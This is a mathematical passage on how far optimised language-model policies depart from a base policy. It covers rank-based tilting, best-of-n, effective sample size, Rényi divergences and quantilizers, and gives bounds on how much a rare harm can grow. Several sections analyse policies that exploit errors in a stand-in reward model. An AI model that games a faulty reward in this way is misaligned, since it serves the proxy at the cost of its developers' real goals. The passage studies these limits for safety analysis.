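Ranks can also repair the tilt coefficient. If a designer replaces each reward with its rank under the base policy before tilting, the new reward is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for every prompt, provided that the original rewards have no ties. Then

Z(β) = ∫₀¹ exp(βu) du = (e^β − 1)/β,

mean rank = 1/(1 − e^−β) − 1/β,

KL = β · (mean rank) − log Z(β).

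None of these depends on the base policy or the original reward, so a given β finally produces the same departure everywhere.

| β applied to ranks | Mean rank | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.30 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 3.61 |

For large β, the divergence is close to log β − 1. The normalizing constant is always finite, even if the original reward is heavy-tailed. Using ranks also limits the effect of extreme scores. At β = 10, the one-in-a-billion faulty output that dominated the policy in an earlier example would become only ten times as likely.

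Best-of-n is a tilted policy of this kind. Its likelihood ratio is proportional to uⁿ⁻¹, or exp((n − 1) log u), so its reward is the logarithm of the rank and its tilt coefficient is n − 1.

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, use the known normalizing constant to train language models. DPO needs pairs of responses because the unknown constant cancels when one response is compared with another. Estimating the constant from raw rewards is hopeless at typical settings: for standard normal rewards at β = 10, they calculate that it would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. With ranks the constant is known, so each response has its own target:

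log(π(y)/π0(y)) = β · rank(y) − log((e^β − 1)/β).

QRPO fits the model to these targets by least squares. At β = 10, a response with a rank of 0.77 should keep its probability, the best responses should become ten times more likely, and a median response should become about 15 times less likely.

To estimate the ranks, QRPO samples between 1 and 20 responses per prompt from the base model before training and counts how many score no higher than the training response. Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models with each of four methods, including DPO. On LeetCode programming problems, where the reward is the share of tests passed, QRPO raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 20.9% to 32.7%, compared with 30.2% for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, with scores adjusted for answer length, the same model reached 50.6% with QRPO and 47.7% with DPO when trained on one dataset, and 49.8%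 and 39.4% when trained on another. The advantage mostly disappeared with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, where QRPO led DPO by 44.4% to 42.1% on one dataset and tied with it at 38.8% on the other.

These comparisons show that training on ranks works well, but they are weaker evidence that β produces the predicted departure from the base policy. Most of the best models were trained with very weak penalties on responses written by other, often stronger, models. The formula describes the policy at the optimum, which QRPO training may also fail to reach.

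*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses ranks to train a model for the way people will sample from it. For example, a user may draw several answers and keep the best, or an attacker may keep the most harmful. The paper proves that if there are no ties and the training reward is a fixed function of the rank, the trained policy's KL divergence and its win rate under either procedure do not depend on the base policy or the original reward. A designer can therefore choose the function once, on a toy model, and reuse it.

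In a test on ten prompts with 100 responses each, the raw scores of a helpfulness reward model differed from the ranks by 0.22 on average. Applying one fixed function to all prompts, such as a square root or a cube, left an average error above 0.15. Adjusting each prompt separately by its quantiles reduced the error to 0.02, so no common rescaling would have been enough.

In its simplest form, the training method corrects only the median. It raises a score between 0 and 1 to whatever power moves the prompt's median score to 0.5. If the median is 0.8, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.72. The method then applies an exponential function to the adjusted score and trains with an ordinary KL penalty. Compared with existing methods, it raised win rates by 8–12% for helpfulness when users keep the best of several answers, and by 4–9% for harmlessness when attackers keep the worst. Without the exponential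 step, it gave better win rates at a given KL divergence than IPO, which has the same goal but uses preference pairs. Win rate is itself a mean rank, so this measure favours methods that train on ranks.

### What ranks lose

Ranks discard the size of a reward difference, which sometimes matters most to a designer. The earlier policy that produces A 83% of the time and D 17% matches the base policy's mean reward, but its mean rank is only 0.42. Tilting ranks also moves a policy equally far on every task, which gives up money when some tasks are worth more than others.

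Pass-or-fail rewards bring back the dependence on difficulty. With base success rate p and ties counting half, a failure has rank (1 − p)/2 and a success has rank 1 − p/2. The gap is always ½, so tilting ranks at β is the same as tilting the raw reward at β/2. Ranks at β = 10 therefore give the same uneven divergences across easy and hard prompts as the raw reward did at β = 5. Other ways of counting ties give very different policies, as in this case with p = 1% and β = 10:

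| Share of tied outputs counted | Gap between success and failure | Equivalent raw β | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 − p | 9.9 | 4.6 |
| Half | ½ | 5 | 2.1 |
| All | p | 0.1 | 0.00005 |

QRPO counts all ties in the quantile rank. Matrenok and colleagues treat test pass rates as continuous and derive a separate normalizing constant for rewards with few possible values. That constant makes the targets consistent, but departures from imitation can still differ in size.

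High ranks are also hard to measure. With 20 base samples, an output with a true rank of 0.99 beats them all 82% of the time, and one with a rank of 0.999 does so 98% of the time, so both usually get an estimated rank of 1. Matrenok and colleagues point out that ranks become less informative once a model has improved far beyond its base, and suggest updating the reference. As with other resets, ranks then measure distance from the updated policy instead of the original imitation.

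A policy's *mean* rank is easier to estimate, since 1,000 paired comparisons give a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. But mean rank barely changes near its maximum of 1. Best-of-100 and best-of-1,000 have mean ranks of 0.990 and 0.999, although their KL divergences are 3.6 and 5.9 nats.

No order-preserving change can correct a reward that puts outputs in the wrong order. In Dandapanthula and colleagues' example, the stand-in reward favours a rare bad output. A policy that always produces that output has a mean rank of 0.995 by the stand-in reward and 0.005 by the true one. Ranking the outputs with a separate, more reliable judge helps, and Balashankar and colleagues evaluated their policies with a larger model than the one that supplied the training reward.

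Policies with the same mean rank can have very different distributions of ranks. Best-of-3 has a mean rank of 0.75 and produces an output from the bottom tenth once in 1,000 attempts. A policy that produces one of the very best outputs three-quarters of the time and one of the very worst otherwise also has a mean rank of about 0.75, but a quarter of its outputs come from the bottom tenth. Across prompts, the same mean could come from a policy that matches the base policy on half of them and produces only top-ranked outputs on the other half.

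## Effective sample size and the largest likelihood ratio

KL divergence and mean rank are averages, so both can stay moderate when a policy has made a few rare outputs vastly more likely. Effective sample size (ESS) and the largest likelihood ratio depend much more on such outputs.

ESS comes from importance sampling, where statisticians estimate an average under one distribution using samples from another. Suppose a developer has n outputs from the base policy and wants to know how a new policy would do on some measure f. Each output gets a weight equal to its likelihood ratio, w_i = π(y_i)/π0(y_i), and the estimate is the weighted mean of f. If the values of f have variance s² and are unrelated to the weights, the weighted mean has variance

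s² Σ w_i² / (Σ w_i)².

An ordinary mean of m outputs has variance s²/m. Setting the two equal gives

ESS = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i².

Four equal weights give an ESS of 4, while weights of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give 1.6. As n grows, the ESS fraction, ESS/n, approaches (E₀[w])²/E₀[w²]. The mean weight under the base policy is 1, so

ESS fraction = 1/E₀[w²].

For a tilted policy, w = exp(β r − K(β)), where K is the cumulant function from earlier. Squaring the weight doubles the exponent, so E₀[w²] = exp(K(2β) − 2K(β)) and

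ESS fraction = exp(2K(β) − K(2β)).

With Gaussian rewards, 2K(β) is 2βμ + β²σ² and K(2β) is 2βμ + 2β²σ², so the ESS fraction, exp(2K(β) − K(2β)), is exp(−β²σ²). At β = 1, reward standard deviations of 0.5, 1 and 3 give ESS fractions of 78%, 37% and 0.01%. In the four-output example, the fraction is 44% at β = 1 and 1.1% at β = 5.

### Choosing steps by ESS

Statisticians have long used ESS to set tilt coefficients. In sequential Monte Carlo, samples move from an easy distribution to a hard one through a series of intermediate tilts. At each step, the algorithm reweights the samples, resamples them in proportion to their weights, and moves each one at random while preserving the current distribution. Large steps in β make the weights very uneven, and small ones waste computation. Beskos, Jasra and colleagues (2013), in *On the Convergence of Adaptive Sequential Monte Carlo Methods*, point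 out that what counts as large depends on the problem.

They fix a target ESS fraction, such as one half, and increase β by the smallest step that brings the fraction down to the target. They prove that the fraction strictly decreases as the step grows, unless all rewards are equal, so bisection finds the right step. For bounded rewards, they also prove that as the population grows, the chosen coefficients converge to the ones that exact averages would give. *Sequential Monte Carlo Methods for High-Dimensional Inverse Problems* (2013) credits the original 2011 version of the rule to Jasra and colleagues.

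For Gaussian rewards with standard deviation σ, a step of size δ from any starting β gives an ESS fraction of exp(−δ²σ²). A target fraction of one half therefore gives steps of 0.83/σ, so going from β = 0 to β = 1 takes one step when σ is 0.5 and four when it is 3. For a unit exponential reward, the same target requires shrinking steps, with β moving to 0.41, 0.66, 0.80 and 0.88 before reaching 0.9 on the fifth step. With five equal steps of 0.18, the ESS fraction would be 95% on the first step and zero on the last.

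Kim (2026), in *VGAS*, uses a related adjustment when steering generators of DNA, proteins and small molecules. The spread of rewards changes several-fold during a single generation, so a fixed coefficient is too weak at some steps and too strong at others. Kim standardizes the rewards at each step, which would keep the ESS fraction exactly constant if the rewards were Gaussian.

As with PPO's rule, this distance is measured from the previous distribution. After five Gaussian steps, each with an ESS fraction of one half, the ESS fraction relative to the base policy is 1/2²⁵, or about one in 34 million.

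### A case where the measures disagree

Tilting a unit exponential reward at β = 0.6 gives a KL divergence of 0.58 nats. The tilted reward is exponential with mean 2.5 and exceeds an independent base reward 71% of the time, so the mean rank is 0.71. The KL divergence and mean rank both look moderate, but the ESS fraction is zero because K(2β) = K(1.2) is infinite.

For this reward, the ESS fraction is (1 − 2β)/(1 − β)² for β below 0.5. It is 56% at β = 0.4, 8% at β = 0.49 and zero from β = 0.5 onwards, although the tilted policy exists for every β below 1. At β = 0.6, the likelihood ratio is 0.4 exp(0.6r), which has no upper limit, and about 2.5% of the tilted policy's outputs are more than 100 times likelier than before tilting. The KL divergence averages the logarithms of these ratios, while ESS averages the ratios themselves. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that taking logarithms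 dampens the influence of rare, large weights.

An ESS fraction of zero doesn't make the base policy's samples useless. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) notes that when the mean squared weight is infinite, so is the mean squared error, but the average absolute error may still be moderate. In the exponential example, the error in the average weight shrinks roughly like n^−0.4 instead of the usual n^−0.5. The same paper offers a gentler version of ESS, the number of samples divided by the exponential of the weights' KL divergence from equal weights. By that measure the fraction is 56%. (TTT-Discover, which fixes this divergence at log 2, holds the gentler fraction at one half.)

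### A healthy ESS from a bad sample

ESS computed from a sample is never below 1, so the estimated fraction is always above zero, even when the true fraction is zero. By a rough calculation, a typical sample of 1,000 outputs in the exponential example would give a fraction of about 0.3, and a sample of a million would give about 0.07.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, give a more extreme case. The base policy chooses evenly among a million outputs, and the new policy gives half its probability to one of them and spreads the other half evenly over all million. This makes the favoured output about 500,000 times more likely and every other output half as likely. A sample of 1,000 base outputs misses the favoured one 99.9% of the time. When it does, all the weights in the sample are equal, so the reported ESS fraction is 100%, while the true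 fraction is 0.0004%.

Their main theorem shows that importance sampling needs about exp(KL(π‖π0)) samples if the log-likelihood ratio stays close to its mean under the new policy. The estimate is accurate with many more samples, but with many fewer, the average weight probably falls well short of 1 because the sample has missed the outputs that the new policy favours. If the log-ratio doesn't stay close to its mean, exp(KL(π‖π0)) samples can be far too few. In the million-output case, the KL divergence is 6.2 nats and exp(6.2) is only about 500, but the log-ratio is either −0.7 or 13.1, and an accurate estimate takes well over a million samples.

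When the condition holds, ESS can overstate how many samples are needed. Suppose a policy makes 100 independent choices between two options, and its probabilities on each choice move from 50–50 to 70–30. The KL divergence is 8.2 nats, which suggests about 3,700 samples, give or take a factor of about 50 for the spread of the log-ratio. The reciprocal of the ESS fraction is 2.8 million. Chatterjee and Diaconis use this example to argue that variance calculations can lead to needlessly large samples, and that variances estimated from the sample are misleading. The estimated standard error stayed fairly small at every sample size up to a million, including sizes at which the estimate was badly wrong.

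They prove that this flaw is general. For any tolerance, there is a sample size at which the estimated variance will probably fall below it, whatever the two distributions are. The sample size in the proof is about 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1, so the result is one of principle. They suspect a similar problem with self-normalized diagnostics, which include ESS, but have not proved it. They suggest checking the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over repeated samples. This check detected the failure in the 70–30 example, but it also fails in the million-output example.

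A developer who can sample the new policy and compute each output's probability under both policies can do better by averaging the likelihood ratio over the new policy's outputs. Since E₀[w²] = E_π[w], this average estimates the reciprocal of the ESS fraction. In the million-output case, half of those outputs would have a ratio of about 500,000, so a handful of samples would be enough to show that the ESS fraction is very small.

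Using only base samples is impractical for estimating how often the new policy causes harms that are rare under the base. For an event A, the critical sample size is the exponential of another KL divergence, between the new policy restricted to A and the base. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates this result of Chatterjee and Diaconis and refines its condition on sample size. If A has base probability ε, the divergence is at least log(1/ε), so an event with a base probability of one in a million requires at least about a million base outputs.

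### Best-of-n on logged data

The loss of effective samples is a practical problem when evaluating best-of-n without running it. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, took 3,973 school mathematics prompts from GSM8K, each with one logged answer marked right or wrong. They weighted each answer by how much more likely best-of-n would be to give it, which they estimated from the answer's rank among 511 others.

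At n = 1 every prompt counts equally, so the effective sample size (ESS) is 3,973. With n = 256 it drops to roughly 25. With n = 512 it is only about 10, and 99.5% of the prompts get no weight at all. A drop of this size follows from the likelihood ratio in the previous section, n uⁿ⁻¹. Its mean square is n²/(2n − 1), so the ESS fraction is (2n − 1)/n², or roughly 2/n for large n. At n = 256 that gives an ESS of 31, and estimating the ranks from 511 answers lowers it to about 23.

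With so few effective prompts, the accuracy estimates were poor. At n = 256, the 95% confidence intervals from weighting alone were 63 to 74 percentage points wide. Adding predictions from a reward model narrowed them to between 13 and 36 points, but the narrower intervals contained the true accuracy only 75% to 90% of the time. In one pairing of language model and reward model, any n above 1 made accuracy worse. Choosing the n with the highest estimated accuracy picked a harmful value in 73% of trials. Requiring strong evidence of improvement cut this to 14%, but allowing n = 512 as a candidate raised it to 33%.

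### KL, ESS and the largest ratio as one family

Rényi divergence ties these measures together. Its order α sets how much weight large likelihood ratios get:

D_α(π‖π0) = (1/(α − 1)) · log E_π[R^(α−1)], where R = π(y)/π0(y).

As α approaches 1, this becomes E_π[log R], the KL divergence. At α = 2 it is log E_π[R], which is minus the log of the ESS fraction. As α goes to infinity it approaches the log of the largest likelihood ratio. These three always come in the same order:

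KL ≤ −log(ESS fraction) ≤ log(largest ratio).

The first inequality holds because the logarithm is concave, so the mean of a logarithm cannot exceed the logarithm of the mean (Jensen's inequality). The second holds because a mean cannot exceed a maximum. For any two orders a < b above 1, let s = (b − 1)/(a − 1), which is greater than 1. The function x^s is convex, so

E_π[R^(b−1)] = E_π[(R^(a−1))^s] ≥ (E_π[R^(a−1)])^s,

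and taking logs and dividing by b − 1 gives D_b ≥ D_a. The divergences are all equal when R is the same for every output the new policy can produce, as it is for a quantilizer with no ties.

For a tilted policy, the Rényi divergence of order α is D_α = (K(αβ) − αK(β))/(α − 1). Order 1 is KL, order 2 determines ESS, and the limit as α goes to infinity is the log of the largest likelihood ratio. With Gaussian rewards, D_α is αβ²σ²/2, which doubles from order 1 to order 2 and is infinite in the limit. With the unit exponential reward at β = 0.6, D_α is finite only for orders below 1/0.6 (about 1.67), so KL looks harmless even though the order 2 divergence is infinite. Exponentiating all three divergences puts them on a common scale, where 1 means no change.

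| Policy | exp(KL) | 1/(ESS fraction) | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four outputs, β = 1 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 8.8 |
| Four outputs, β = 5 | 70 | 89 | 94 |
| Unit Gaussian reward, β = 1 | 1.6 | 2.7 | infinite |
| Unit exponential reward, β = 0.6 | 1.8 | infinite | infinite |
| Best-of-256, no ties | 95 | 128 | 256 |
| Quantilizer, top 5% | 20 | 20 | 20 |

### Penalizing the largest ratio

Jessica Taylor's early forum post proposes choosing the policy that maximizes mean score minus a coefficient times the Rényi divergence D_α. Order 1 gives the tilted policy. Taylor observes that infinite order gives a quantilizer whose fraction depends on the coefficient, the base policy and the score.

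To see why, suppose first that no output may become more than M times as likely. The best policy gives the full factor M to the highest-scoring outputs until it runs out of probability, which happens after the top fraction 1/M. That is a quantilizer with q = 1/M. With a penalty coefficient λ, what remains is to choose q to maximize

m(q) − λ log(1/q),

where m(q) is the mean score of the top fraction q. If t(q) is the score at the cutoff, setting the derivative to zero gives m(q) − t(q) = λ. At such an optimum, the selected outputs beat the cutoff by λ on average.

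Like β, λ does not by itself determine how far the policy departs from imitation. For scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the condition gives q = 2λ, so λ = 0.05 selects the top 10%. If the scores run from 0 to 10, the same λ selects the top 1%. For a unit exponential score, the outputs above any cutoff exceed it by exactly 1 on average, so λ cannot set an intermediate q. Any λ above 1 gives pure imitation, and any λ below 1 pushes q towards zero.

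Pass-or-fail scores produce a similar jump, which matters for Taylor's Sudoku example, where a machine imitating a human almost never completes the grid. If the imitation succeeds with probability p, the best success probability q is either p (pure imitation) or 1 (always succeed), and it switches from p to 1 when λ falls below (1 − p)/log(1/p). This threshold is 0.72 for p = 50% and 0.072 for a one-in-a-million success rate. In the second case, the best policy at λ = 0.1 is still pure imitation, which almost always fails. This fits Taylor's remark that the approximate quantilizer is unlikely to solve the puzzle unless the coefficient is very low.

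With a KL penalty at the same λ = 0.1, the policy solves the grid 2.2% of the time, by making the solutions about 22,000 times more likely. But Taylor points out that there is little guarantee the machine is solving the puzzle as a human would, because the rare successes of a bad imitation may work quite differently. Taylor suggests that human and machine may both need to adapt, with the human adjusting to methods the machine can use.

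### How much each measure limits harm

Suppose a harmful event A, which the designer cannot recognize in advance, has probability ε = 0.000001 under the base policy. How likely can A become when each of the three measures equals 100 on the common scale?

If no likelihood ratio exceeds M, summing over the outputs in A gives

π(A) = Σ_A π(y) ≤ M Σ_A π0(y) = Mε.

With M = 100, the cap is 0.0001. By the same argument, the mean of any nonnegative measure of harm under the new policy is at most M times its mean under the base policy. A quantilizer has M = 1/q, so its expected harm is at most 1/q times the base policy's.

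If the ESS fraction is F, write π(A) as E₀[w · 1_A], where 1_A is 1 when A happens and 0 otherwise. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

π(A) ≤ √(E₀[w²] · E₀[1_A²]) = √(ε/F).

With F = 0.01, the cap is 0.01.

For KL divergence, the chain rule splits the total into a part for whether A happens and a part for everything else. The second part is never negative, so if p is the new probability of A,

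p log(p/ε) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − ε)) ≤ KL.

At KL = log 100, or 4.6 nats, the largest p that satisfies this is about 0.38. The bound is tight, because a policy that raises the whole of A to that probability and shrinks everything else in proportion has exactly this divergence.

So three measures that agree perfectly for a quantilizer with q = 0.01 allow the event to happen once in 10,000 attempts, once in 100, or more than once in three. Mean rank sets no limit, because a policy that always produces the same one-in-a-million disaster has a mean rank of 0.5 if that disaster has a median score.

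### What the guarantees assume

All three caps are relative to the base policy, so how tightly they limit a harm depends on how often the base policy causes it. If the largest ratio is 100 and the base policy causes a harm 1% of the time, the cap is 100% and does not limit the harm. For a cloned policy, ε is the clone's rate of harm, not the person's, so with the same ratio, a mistake that the clone makes once in 1,000 attempts has a cap of 10%.

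The caps also weaken over a long task. Suppose a policy at most doubles the probability of any action at each of 20 steps. If the harm is a single bad action, which the base policy takes with probability at most one in a million in any state, the chance that the new policy ever takes it is still below 20 · 2 · 0.000001, or 0.00004. If the harm instead requires 20 particular actions in a row, each of which the base policy chooses half the time, the base policy causes it about once in a million episodes. The new policy could cause it every time, because the ratios multiply to 2²⁰, which is just over a million. Quantilizing whole episodes instead of single actions would keep the cap, but it would require sampling and scoring entire episodes.

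Perhaps the most serious objection is that the same inequality also limits success. If the base policy solves a problem with probability p, a policy with largest ratio M solves it with probability at most Mp. With M = 100, a one-in-a-million problem gets solved at most once in 10,000 attempts. Solving it reliably takes a ratio of about a million, and at that ratio the bound no longer limits a one-in-a-million harm either. In general, reliable success needs M of about 1/p, which raises the cap on a harm of base probability ε to about ε/p. The guarantee is therefore useful only when the base policy succeeds much more often than it causes harm. That may well be true of ordinary tasks that people do competently, but it is unlikely for the Sudoku clone or for work that no one has managed before.

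Harmless changes also count toward these distances. The policy from an earlier section that uses the British spelling of 20 words has a likelihood ratio of 2²⁰ on every output, which is far enough that none of the three measures caps the probability of a one-in-a-million harm. The caps hold for even the worst policy at a given distance, and most policies at that distance may be much safer.

### Coverage and best-of-n

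The Cauchy–Schwarz argument also limits the damage from a faulty reward model. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, define the coverage coefficient C of a policy as its mean likelihood ratio, E_π[π/π0], which is one over the ESS fraction. They also use a "uniform" version, the largest ratio. Let e be the reward model's root-mean-square error on base outputs. Replacing the harmful event with the size of the error gives

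mean absolute error under π ≤ √C · e.

Best-of-256 has a C of 128, so a reward model that is typically off by 0.01 on base outputs could be off by an average of 0.11 on the selected ones. Huang and colleagues prove that this dependence on √C · e is unavoidable. Any method that works from samples, their base probabilities and a learned reward will, on some problems, fall short of a policy with coverage C by at least a quarter of √C · e.

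Best-of-n can do worse than this limit. Up to constants and a logarithm, their bound on its shortfall from a policy with coverage C, for rewards between 0 and 1, is

C/n + e√n.

The first term is the chance of not drawing a good enough answer, and the second is the exploitation of the reward model's errors. Since n controls both, the best compromise leaves a shortfall that scales with e^(2/3), which is larger than e when e is small. Best-of-n provably cannot improve on this rate in general. It can if the comparison policy's *largest* likelihood ratio is also small, but that ratio is often far greater than C.

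Their alternative penalizes C directly through the chi-squared divergence, (C − 1)/2. The best policy then weights outputs linearly above a reward cutoff, as it does under the order-2 Rényi penalty. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty coefficient of 0.1, no likelihood ratio can exceed 11. Exponential tilting with λ = 0.1 can produce ratios of up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and simulating it by accepting or rejecting base outputs takes a comparable number of samples. The linear policy can match the limit of √C · e when λ is set well, and its performance does not fall below its guarantee as more samples are drawn.

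In experiments with the small language model Phi-3-Mini on GSM8K, best-of-n with n = 8,192 was 5.6% less accurate than the base policy when it used the weakest of four reward models, while the linear method was 0.9% more accurate. With the largest reward model, the gains were 13.1% for best-of-n and 12.4% for the linear method. Many of the differences across tasks were within the noise, even though Huang and colleagues tuned λ for their own method and left n fixed. They suspect that the differences were small because answers were scored only as right or wrong. The ideal policy for such a task samples only correct answers, in the same proportions as the base policy, so every answer it gives has the same likelihood ratio, and the mean and largest ratios are equal. They expect a clearer advantage on tasks with finer grading, such as judging whole proofs.
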